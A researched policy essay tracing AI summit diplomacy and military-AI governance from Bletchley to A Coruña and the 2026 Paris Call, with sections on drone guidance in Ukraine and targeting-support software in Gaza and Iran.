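CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that "action" in the summit's name meant adoption, and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk management. The organisers asked how countries could deploy AI widely and fairly, how they could preserve freedoms, and how AI could serve the public interest. Safety remained on the programme but had a smaller role. Bruun and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, could present its conclusions only at side events. Companies also had no clear opportunity to account for the safety commitments they had made in Seoul.

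Investment was much more prominent at the summit. Announcements included €109 billion for infrastructure projects in France, according to Science|Business, and the European Commission launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment across the EU.

The main document was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, and environmental sustainability. On safety, it commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there.

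The version of the statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) opens with a note that the statement concerns "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the approach of previous summits. The note makes the exclusion of military AI explicit, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned armed forces. A copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lacks the note but includes a passage calling for a "global reflection" on AI governance that would cover, among many other things, respect for humanitarian law. This passage is the closest the statement comes to addressing military use, but it calls on governments only to reflect and doesn't explain how humanitarian law bears on civil applications.

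Bruun and colleagues count 62 states among the signatories, along with the European Union and the African Union. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries and the same two organisations, probably because it is older. China and India signed. The United States and Britain attended but did not sign, and France had not invited Russia.

### Why Washington and London did not sign

Britain's refusal surprised many participants because it had started the summit series. A government spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. eWeek reported that Alex Norris, a British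 minister, denied the government was siding with the United States, but some commentators saw the decision as a manoeuvre prompted by the new American approach to AI.

Britain's complaint about national security was probably not a request to discuss military AI. Britain had kept that subject out of its own summit. Three days after the Paris meeting, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and described the institute's concerns as cyberattacks, crime and help with making chemical or biological weapons. These are dangers from people who misuse civilian models. Britain could have wanted a much tougher statement on them and still preferred to discuss its own armed forces elsewhere.

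The United States had given no official reason for its refusal by the time HCAMag's report appeared. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* quotes the remark and replies that the agreement was hardly excessive and that American companies already dominated the industry. The statement imposed no regulation, so Vance's objection makes more sense as opposition to the direction of the talks than to the text itself. Observers cited by Bruun and colleagues also attributed the refusal to the new administration's preference for deregulation.

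Going by their stated reasons, the two governments wanted opposite changes. Britain thought the statement was too vague on governance, while Vance was warning against too much governance. A rewrite that satisfied Britain might well have strengthened the American objections.

### The Paris declaration on weapons

On the summit's first afternoon, the French defence ministry held "Military Talks" with officers, companies and civil society groups at the École Militaire, across the city from the main venue. The *Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems* followed the next day, separate from the summit's main statement.

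The declaration makes two main commitments, quoted by members of the French parliament in *Amendement N° AE2* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026). The signatories pledge never to authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-and-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They also pledge to keep humans responsible for the development, deployment and use of military AI.

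The word "completely" narrows the commitment. Israel's Harpy drone attacks radars without a person approving each one, but its crew decides where to send it, so it does not operate completely outside human control. A government could therefore sign the declaration and continue to buy such weapons. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody controlled, so the commitment excludes little that armed forces are likely to request. The ban on "fully" autonomous weapons that France and Germany suggested in 2021 had similar wording and raised the same difficulty of deciding which weapons count.

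The French legislators' amendment, dated 9 July 2026, passed and added a reference to the declaration to a draft resolution calling for a binding treaty. In it, they describe the declaration as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which goes further than the sentence they quote. They also want the commitment made more precise and followed by action, such as building safeguards into the algorithms from the design stage.

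*Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by the Dutch think tank HCSS, counts 26 signatories, "primarily European states". The French amendment mentions France and about thirty other countries, so a few may have joined later. The declaration is political and creates no legal duty, but it has some standing as a reference because the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI lists it among existing initiatives.

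Romansky, an analyst at the think tank who spoke at the Military Talks, thought the summit had broken with precedent by acknowledging military uses directly. She also observed that neither Paris text set up concrete, immediate governance measures. Both points are fair. The declaration shows that an AI summit can address weapons without blocking agreement on everything else, provided the host covers them in a separate document. With the two separated, China could sign the main statement whatever its views on weapons.

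Fewer than half as many states endorsed the weapons declaration as the main statement, although the two meetings were in the same city on the same days, and most of those that did were France's neighbours and allies. France may not have sought signatures for the two texts equally widely, so the gap is only a rough measure of resistance to the subject. But it gives little reason to think that the British could have produced a broadly supported text on weapons at Bletchley if they had tried.

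### The UN's civilian panel and Dialogue

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The decision was part of the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on how the panel and the Dialogue would work, and successive drafts excluded military AI more strictly.

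- The second revised draft, from June 2025, mentioned the military only indirectly. In the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described the Global Digital Compact, the agreement from which the two bodies came.
- In the third, the United Nations text applied the limit to the resolution itself, which "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes.
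- By the fourth, dated 17 July, the United Nations wording also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", so that neither body could take up the subject later on its own initiative.

The Assembly adopted the last wording almost unchanged, without a vote, in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It appears in the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), not among the numbered decisions, but its meaning is clear. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the change or why.

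There is a practical case for the division. The Assembly's resolution on military AI had gone to a vote the previous December, and leaving military AI out of the new bodies' mandates removed one likely reason for a vote on them. Other UN meetings already dealt with autonomous weapons, and the Assembly later scheduled three days of informal exchanges on other military AI for June 2026 in Geneva. Military secrecy would also have made it hard for a panel that also covered military AI to obtain evidence.

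Even so, the exclusion leaves discussions of military AI without the panel's advice. The panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and may not be UN employees. Each year they summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Bruun and colleagues consider such advice necessary because powerful states and companies can too easily steer the discussion. This concern applies at least as strongly to military AI, where the government using a system is often the only one that has tested it.

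Some of the panel's work should still be useful to diplomats who discuss weapons. If the panel reports that image-recognition software fails in unfamiliar conditions, they can draw their own conclusions about software that identifies tanks. But the panel cannot draw those conclusions for them or examine how soldiers behave when a machine proposes a target.

The Dialogue can settle even less. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source software and "robust human oversight" that complies with international law. That last phrase applies only to civilian systems here, though it would also fit the talks on autonomous weapons.

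The United States did not attend the UN's launch of the Dialogue in New York in September 2025. The day before, it had told the Security Council that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. American opposition to the Dialogue therefore had nothing to do with weapons, and excluding military AI did not win US support.

The first full meeting followed in Geneva in July 2026, next to an annual UN conference on beneficial uses of AI. The resolution did not prevent delegates from mentioning weapons in their speeches, but the co-chairs had no mandate to take the subject further. It is unclear whether any delegation raised it in July. The exchanges on military AI, which the Assembly had scheduled for a month earlier in the same city, were a more natural place to do so.

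The limit may not be permanent. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue in New York are to consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance. The Assembly can then reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Governments that want the panel to study military AI could argue for that during the review, although they would be reopening a text that passed without a vote.

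Meanwhile, public money was supporting both civilian and military AI, even though the rules kept them separate. In October 2025, the European Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, which makes defence one of eleven "flagship" sectors for adopting the technology. The strategy aims to speed up AI for command and control and battlefield monitoring, and to provide highly secure computing power. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's usual separation of military and civilian AI. The change is more in how the EU promotes military AI than in how it restricts it, because the AI Act still exempts systems used exclusively for defence.

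### New Delhi, February 2026

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in the series held in a developing country. Initially, 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and more did so later. The endorsers included China, as well as the United States and Britain, the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris.

The declaration has seven themes:

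- access to AI resources such as computing power
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- social empowerment
- skills and training
- resilient and efficient systems

None of the seven themes concerns armed forces. The theme that might seem most likely to cover military use, secure and trusted AI, deals with public confidence in the technology and voluntary technical measures. India also did not follow France's example of a companion text on weapons. It would have been an unlikely sponsor because it had stayed out of the first two REAIM texts.

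The United States endorsed the declaration while still opposing international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected "global governance of AI" and warned against subjecting the technology to bureaucracies and centralised control. The United States could still endorse the declaration because the initiatives in it are voluntary and give no international body authority over a company or a government. They include a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of examples that countries can copy.

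Broad support is therefore weak evidence that the supporters agree on governance. It does suggest that the United States did not object to AI declarations in principle. A later host could probably get American support for a similar text, but would find it much harder if the text included monitoring or limits on use.

Investment announcements took up much of the week. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion. Most of that came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance, which promised about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable energy. Companies can revise these plans, so the total is better evidence of what the host wanted from the summit than of money already spent.

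### Have the summits become trade fairs?

Critics say that the AI summits have turned into trade fairs, where governments compete for data centres and companies look for customers. There is plenty of evidence for this from Paris and New Delhi, which both produced large investment totals and general declarations. New Delhi also had a big exhibition. The Deccan Herald column contrasted the Paris statement's "hazy goals" with the specific testing commitments companies made at the two earlier summits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged governments not to sign the Paris statement.

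The organisers said the change widened the agenda. France wanted to discuss the benefits of AI and its contribution to the UN's development goals, as well as the risks of a few advanced models. India presented its summit as a move from principles to practical results, especially for poorer countries that lack computing power and software in their own languages. Researchers outside government who had long criticised the focus on extreme risks welcomed the chance to discuss energy consumption, bias, and systems that perform badly outside the English-speaking world.

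This is a reasonable defence of the new subjects. For a government whose citizens can barely use AI, access may well be more urgent than the behaviour of the next model. The defence is less persuasive for the lack of follow-up, because governments at a summit could discuss access to computing power and also ask companies whether they had kept the promises they made in Seoul.

Neither side of this argument said much about armed forces. The safety advocates wanted to return to the Bletchley agenda, which had left out military use. That omission came before the investment announcements, so commerce cannot explain it. A commercial setting does not by itself prevent discussion of weapons either, since the first REAIM summit had its own exhibition hall.

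The turn to investment may still make it harder to add military AI to the agenda now. A host that hopes to announce billions in new data centres has reason to avoid a dispute with the governments and companies it is courting. The guest list has also become more commercial. For the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* traces the practice of placing market leaders beside heads of government to the 2025 Paris summit.

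### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to the subject of AI safety on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is not part of the summit series. The first countries to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and describes the Call as open to new endorsements.

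A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which had been on the earlier list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

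The Call covers "frontier models", whoever uses them, and neither mentions nor excludes military use, unlike the 2025 Paris statement, which has a note about civil applications. The omission matters because some of the companies that signed also supply armed forces and, read literally, a promise about a model still applies when the customer is an army.

The individual commitments would have little effect on military AI, however. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which would probably not include a copy running on a defence ministry's own classified network. They promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but those authorities may exempt the military, as the EU has done. Signatories will publish only the "non-sensitive" results of their evaluations. They recognise the value of sharing information about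 serious cyber incidents and failures of control, but a government would be reluctant to report such a failure in a weapon.

The Call emphasises misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over a model. Loss of control could arise in an army as easily as in a company. But the Call does not address who should approve an attack or how much time that person needs, the questions that have occupied the talks on autonomous weapons. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian copy. In arms control, verification means checking whether states keep their promises. The Call lists it with incident reporting and risk management for frontier models, and includes no system for inspecting what armed forces do.

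According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. The Call also sets no shared limits on risk, but it is more specific than the New Delhi declaration about what developers should do. Far fewer governments have joined the Call than the declaration.

The next summit in the series is due in Geneva in 2027. The table compares the texts so far, none of which is legally binding.

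| Meeting and text | Military wording | Endorsers | Notable absentees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: declaration | None | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Russia | None |
| Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | None on armed forces; mentions chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | 27 countries and the EU | China | None |
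| Paris, February 2025: main statement | Limited to civil applications, with a passing mention of humanitarian law | 62 states, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom; Russia not invited | None |
| Paris, February 2025: weapons declaration | No life-and-death decisions by weapons completely outside human control | 26 states, mainly European; later about 30 | Most states outside Europe | None |
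| New Delhi, February 2026: declaration | No military theme | 86 countries at first, including China, the United Kingdom and the United States | About half of UN members | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 (outside the series) | Neither mentions nor excludes military use | Six countries and ten companies at first; nine of each a day later | United States, China, Google, Meta | None |

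## 2025 and 2026: the military AI summit loses American and Chinese support

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Fewer governments endorsed its closing text than had endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul, and for the first time neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Two months earlier, 167 states had voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on military AI, and the United States had voted against them.

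The summit was originally due in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, calls the delay inadvertent, without giving a cause, and suggests that governments lost some momentum during it. The less sympathetic Trump administration had already taken office in January 2025, but a September meeting would have come before the United States voted against the UN talks and before renewed concern about an American annexation of Greenland strained relations with Europe in early 2026.

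### The Commission's report

The Global Commission, the expert body that the Dutch government announced at the first summit, published its report *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. South Korea, then a member of the UN Security Council, launched it at a Council debate on AI that month. Bruun and colleagues note that this kept the REAIM process active while the summit was on hold.

The report has three guiding principles. The first is that international law applies to military AI. The second is that those who design, develop and test these systems should follow a structured process throughout a system's life. The third is that the people who build and use these systems need enough support to exercise "informed human agency", which in practice means understanding a system well enough to make their own decisions about it.

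According to RSIS, the Commission also made five core recommendations:

- base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life
- conclude a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue
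- develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build their capacity

A government can carry out the first two on its own. The summit left out the other three, which require an agreement with rivals or a new institution that somebody has to pay for.

### The General Assembly takes up military AI

In June 2025, while the summit was on hold, UN Secretary-General Guterres published the report on military AI that the General Assembly had requested the previous December. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions to it, 31 of them from member states, whereas 73 states had contributed to his report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. They take the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI.

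Guterres recommended that states take steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI at the UN. He also urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. His report lists REAIM and the American declaration among existing initiatives, but records a view that such initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmenting the discussion and undermining more inclusive efforts.

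The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, then sponsored a second resolution on military AI. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

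The first resolution had received 159 votes in 2024, so support had grown slightly. The important change was in the position of the United States, which had voted for the earlier text (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The American delegate explained the change in the First Committee on 6 November, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. The delegate said that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI", and that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American "war fighters". The delegate also rejected any reference to human rights law in this context, but welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN".

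The resolution convened a three-day meeting, at an extra cost that UN officials estimated at about $78,000, and created no regime. The United States objected to where the talks might lead, which the sponsors had deliberately left open. The Dutch delegate described a "step by step approach" without a fixed endpoint, meant to reassure governments still working out their national policies. But an open endpoint is a reason for concern to a government determined to avoid international control of AI.

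Russia gave different reasons, saying the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, with criteria that are not in humanitarian law. Its delegate argued that the sponsors exaggerated the risks, since AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. The delegate also objected to the text's support for "non-inclusive" meetings, especially the REAIM summits, and said the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no additional cost.

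Some states that did not vote against the resolution also objected to the word "responsible". Iran, which abstained, found it ambiguous and restrictive. Mexico voted in favour but complained that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" meant before other states could discuss it, and had resisted clear references to human control. Egypt, another supporter, also wanted stronger language on human control and thought the text should not give the opportunities and dangers of military AI equal weight. These objections matter for the summit as well, since a government can decline to endorse a REAIM text because it finds the text too weak.

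The same day, the Assembly adopted another new resolution, 80/23, on AI in the systems that warn of attacks, inform commanders and transmit orders to nuclear forces. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which puts China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

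Britain, China, France and the United States had all said by then that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so these votes do not mean that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles. The resolution goes further and demands human "control and oversight" over the whole command, control and communications system. The practical reason for the broader wording is that human control of the final decision gives little protection if the software has already misread the radar. Klare reports warnings from former military officials and other experts that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch decision. But the broader wording would also affect parts of the nuclear forces that the nuclear powers have never opened to outside discussion.

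### "Pathways to Action"

More than 1,000 people from some 85 delegations attended the A Coruña summit, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's account in Revista Española de Defensa. Bad weather kept Spain's foreign minister away and made its defence minister miss the opening. Before the summit, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Summit 2026* that Spain aimed to turn the principles of the earlier summits into "effective and tangible measures".

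In the resulting text, "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026), 21 of the 28 paragraphs contain recommendations. Most of the recommendations concern what defence ministries should do at home. Ministries should conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI, put testing requirements into their purchasing rules, and link each system to the uses for which it has passed tests. Soldiers should complete a structured training phase before using a system in operations. Ministries should also keep audit trails, report incidents, and consider measures, such as digital forensics, that would help investigators establish who was responsible. The text also encourages each government to appoint a senior official for the subject, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

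The recommendations for relations between states are more cautious. Governments should share "appropriate information" on their policies and review methods, hold joint exercises, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of these measures are voluntary, and those on information and visits apply only where consistent with national security.

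The endorsers agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the context, the task, the system's capabilities, and the training and fatigue of the people using it. At the summit, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence staff, called having a "human in the loop" a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, called the rule outdated and said that even conventional weapons no longer follow it, as Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*. The admiral used the phrase to mean that people remain accountable for what a system does, while van der Vlugt used it to mean that a person triggers the weapon. Spain and the Netherlands could both endorse the text because it requires accountability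 but lets circumstances determine whether a person must trigger the weapon.

"Pathways to Action" is more specific than the 2024 Blueprint. The Blueprint encouraged states to develop procedures for legal review and promised further discussion of testing, while "Pathways to Action" recommends conducting the reviews and specifies where the testing requirements belong. But its endorsers still only "invite" governments, companies and others to do these things, and risk assessments before deployment are something to "consider".

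The endorsers "take note of" the Commission's report. The RSIS commentary finds the report's first two core recommendations in the paragraphs on law, accountability, testing and chains of command, but not the other three. It argues that the proposed institutions are missing because states are wary of creating new bodies they would have to pay for. This seems right, though the text does recommend regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. Governments apparently accepted much of the purpose of an expert network, but not a central organisation.

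RSIS attributes the lack of a nuclear agreement to the interests of the nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why there was no binding agreement, but it explains less well why "Pathways to Action" does not mention nuclear weapons at all. The Blueprint had included a non-binding passage on human control over their use, and the United States had endorsed it. The drafters may have dropped the passage to avoid repeating the dispute over resolution 80/23. If they hoped to keep the nuclear-armed states on board, they had little success, since only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom among those states endorsed the text. At the summit, Denise Garcia, a member of the Commission, was still calling for a ban on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

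### Who endorsed it

Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed the text on the closing day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. A later, undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* has 45 names.

| Summit and text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
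| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | 61 at the close, 63 later | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 40 by 26 February, 45 later | No | No |

Early reports therefore made the fall in endorsements look larger than it turned out to be. At the close, the number was down by 26 from Seoul; on the latest counts, it is down by 18. Attendance also dropped, from 96 governments to 85, but the share of those attending that had endorsed the text by the end of the meeting fell too, from about two thirds in Seoul to about two fifths in A Coruña. Reuters reported that China stayed out of both earlier texts, but China had endorsed the first.

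About two thirds of the 45 are European. The rest include Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, as well as Chile, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and the Philippines. Five members of the European Union are missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments hesitate to restrict themselves while adversaries press ahead.

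The dispatch gives no reason from either Washington or Beijing. The American statement at the UN three months earlier suggests possible reasons for the American decision but does not settle the question. The delegate had said the United States welcomed engagement of this kind outside the UN, so hostility to the UN cannot be the whole explanation. But "Pathways to Action" refers to the two UN resolutions on military AI, one of which the United States had just opposed, and it lists human rights law as applicable, a position the delegate had rejected. Either passage could have been enough to deter a government already suspicious of international texts on AI.

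China's position is harder to interpret. It had not endorsed the Blueprint either, but it did not oppose the UN resolution that the REAIM founders sponsored. This fits the preference for working through the UN that China expressed in The Hague, although it still signed there.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

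Experts described how armed forces already use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action. Many participants said faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement, which raises the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. Some had the same concern about nuclear command, and many insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In a session on possible responses, participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia adamantly opposed binding measures, but most agreed that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering next steps for the General Assembly's autumn session.

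The meeting had no power to adopt anything, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed negotiation. Resolution 80/58, as quoted by UNODA, called for participants to "further share perspectives" and required only a factual summary for the First Committee. The meeting added a discussion of decision-support systems in a forum open to every government, which neither the talks on autonomous weapons nor the invitation-only summits had provided.

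The exchanges could also do part of what the Commission had recommended but the summit had left out. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could be the beginning of a more permanent forum that unites the scattered discussions, though they expect the existing patchwork of initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. A single forum would also have to work out its relationship with REAIM. At A Coruña, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute said that the summits were at an inflection point now that UN processes were growing (UNIDIR, 2026). The summit ended with no indication of a fourth, although its text calls on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue the work.

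### Fewer supporters or a more demanding text?

RSIS treats the number of endorsements as a measure of how willing states are to limit military AI, and is concerned by the fall. Afina's remark suggests a less worrying explanation, that fewer states signed because the text finally recommended something specific.

The text is more specific, but its demands are too light to explain the American absence. Legal reviews, training, testing and well-defined uses were all in the declaration that the United States itself wrote in 2023. The newer items, such as incident reporting, visits and crisis communication, are voluntary and heavily qualified. The more obvious change was in the US administration's attitude to international texts on AI.

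The lower count does not show that governments had lost interest in military AI. Bruun and colleagues name 50 states as the main co-sponsors of resolution 80/58, which called for more talks on the subject only two months before the summit. Twelve of these states are missing from the Spanish list of endorsers, including Brazil, Nigeria, Poland and the three Baltic states. At least two of the twelve, Bolivia and North Macedonia, sent their defence ministers to A Coruña, where they met their Spanish counterpart. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection against Russia, so the delegates' account of transatlantic tension is plausible in their case, although none of them has said publicly that this was the reason.

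Co-sponsoring a UN resolution on talks, however, commits a government to less than endorsing a list of practices. The resolution does not require defence ministries to change anything, whereas endorsing "Pathways to Action" at least exposes a ministry to awkward questions if it has no audit trails or no procedure for legal review. Some governments may well have supported only the resolution for that reason. Others, like Mexico and Egypt, neither of which endorsed "Pathways to Action", may want firmer language on human control than REAIM has ever offered.

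The endorsement figures aren't enough to separate these motives, and the change in which governments signed matters more than the change in their number. The Call to Action was weak, but both leading AI powers endorsed it. "Pathways to Action" gives defence ministries much better advice, which the governments that endorsed it can follow without waiting for anyone else, but they cannot use it to hold the United States or China to anything, even politically.

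## 2022 to 2026: battlefield use, defence budgets and company contracts change the incentives

While diplomats worked on declarations, armed forces used AI in three wars. Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers fitted drones with software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. Israeli forces in Gaza, and later American forces in the conflict with Iran, used software that helps people choose targets. Governments also budgeted more for such systems, and the leading AI companies dropped most of their own restrictions on military work. A government that accepted binding limits in 2026 would therefore have had more to give up than in 2021.

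### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by video, and both armies jam the radio link. Manufacturers responded with image-recognition software that guides the drone over the last stretch of the flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from Ukrainian accounts, but they explain why armies want the software.

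A drone like this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. There is less evidence of drones that select their own targets, and most of it comes from interested parties. In October 2023, New Scientist reported a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Neither claim shows how often soldiers used the function.

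The two kinds of drone can use the same airframe, camera and processor. A manufacturer could remove the pilot's choice of target with a software update, although the drone would then have to distinguish enemy vehicles from friendly and civilian ones. That is harder than following a vehicle the pilot has already picked.

### Gaza and Iran: software that proposes targets

The public evidence from Gaza mostly concerns decision-support systems. In November 2023 the Israeli military described one called the Gospel, which recommends targets for an analyst to check, and said it helped produce targets quickly.

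In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers about a second system, Lavender. They said that it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as likely members. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. They also said that the army at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

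The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the system existed and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about what it calculated and how carefully anyone checked the results. Israel has not released the records that could settle the dispute.

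The US military has acknowledged, without giving much detail, that it used AI tools in the Iran conflict, and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which 137 organisations signed in 2026, cites an NBC investigation reporting that Claude and the Maven Smart System were playing a role in the American and Israeli attacks. Claude is a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and Maven is the software company Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence.

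The campaigners also write that the two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours and that AI made this speed possible, though they concede that much about AI's precise role remains unclear. A large air force with a target list prepared in advance could also strike quickly, so the number of targets is weak evidence of what AI contributed.

None of these accounts from Gaza or Iran describes a weapon choosing its own target, so even a strict treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the Gospel, Lavender or Maven.

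### Would better software spare civilians?

In a 2018 paper to the Geneva group on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons, the United States argued that software could give commanders more information about where civilians are, guide munitions more accurately and make unexploded ones deactivate themselves. Supporters can point to disasters that people caused with little help from computers. In October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The hospital was on a no-strike list that the crew did not have on board. A program that checked every aim point against that list would have needed no moral judgement and might have stopped the attack.

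Critics reply that accuracy matters less if an army attacks more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a week and 10 of them hit the wrong target. New software cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% but finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 300 strikes a week, 15 of which hit the wrong target. This example leaves out whatever the extra strikes achieve, such as a shorter war or less use of artillery, but it shows why evidence about accuracy alone cannot settle the argument.

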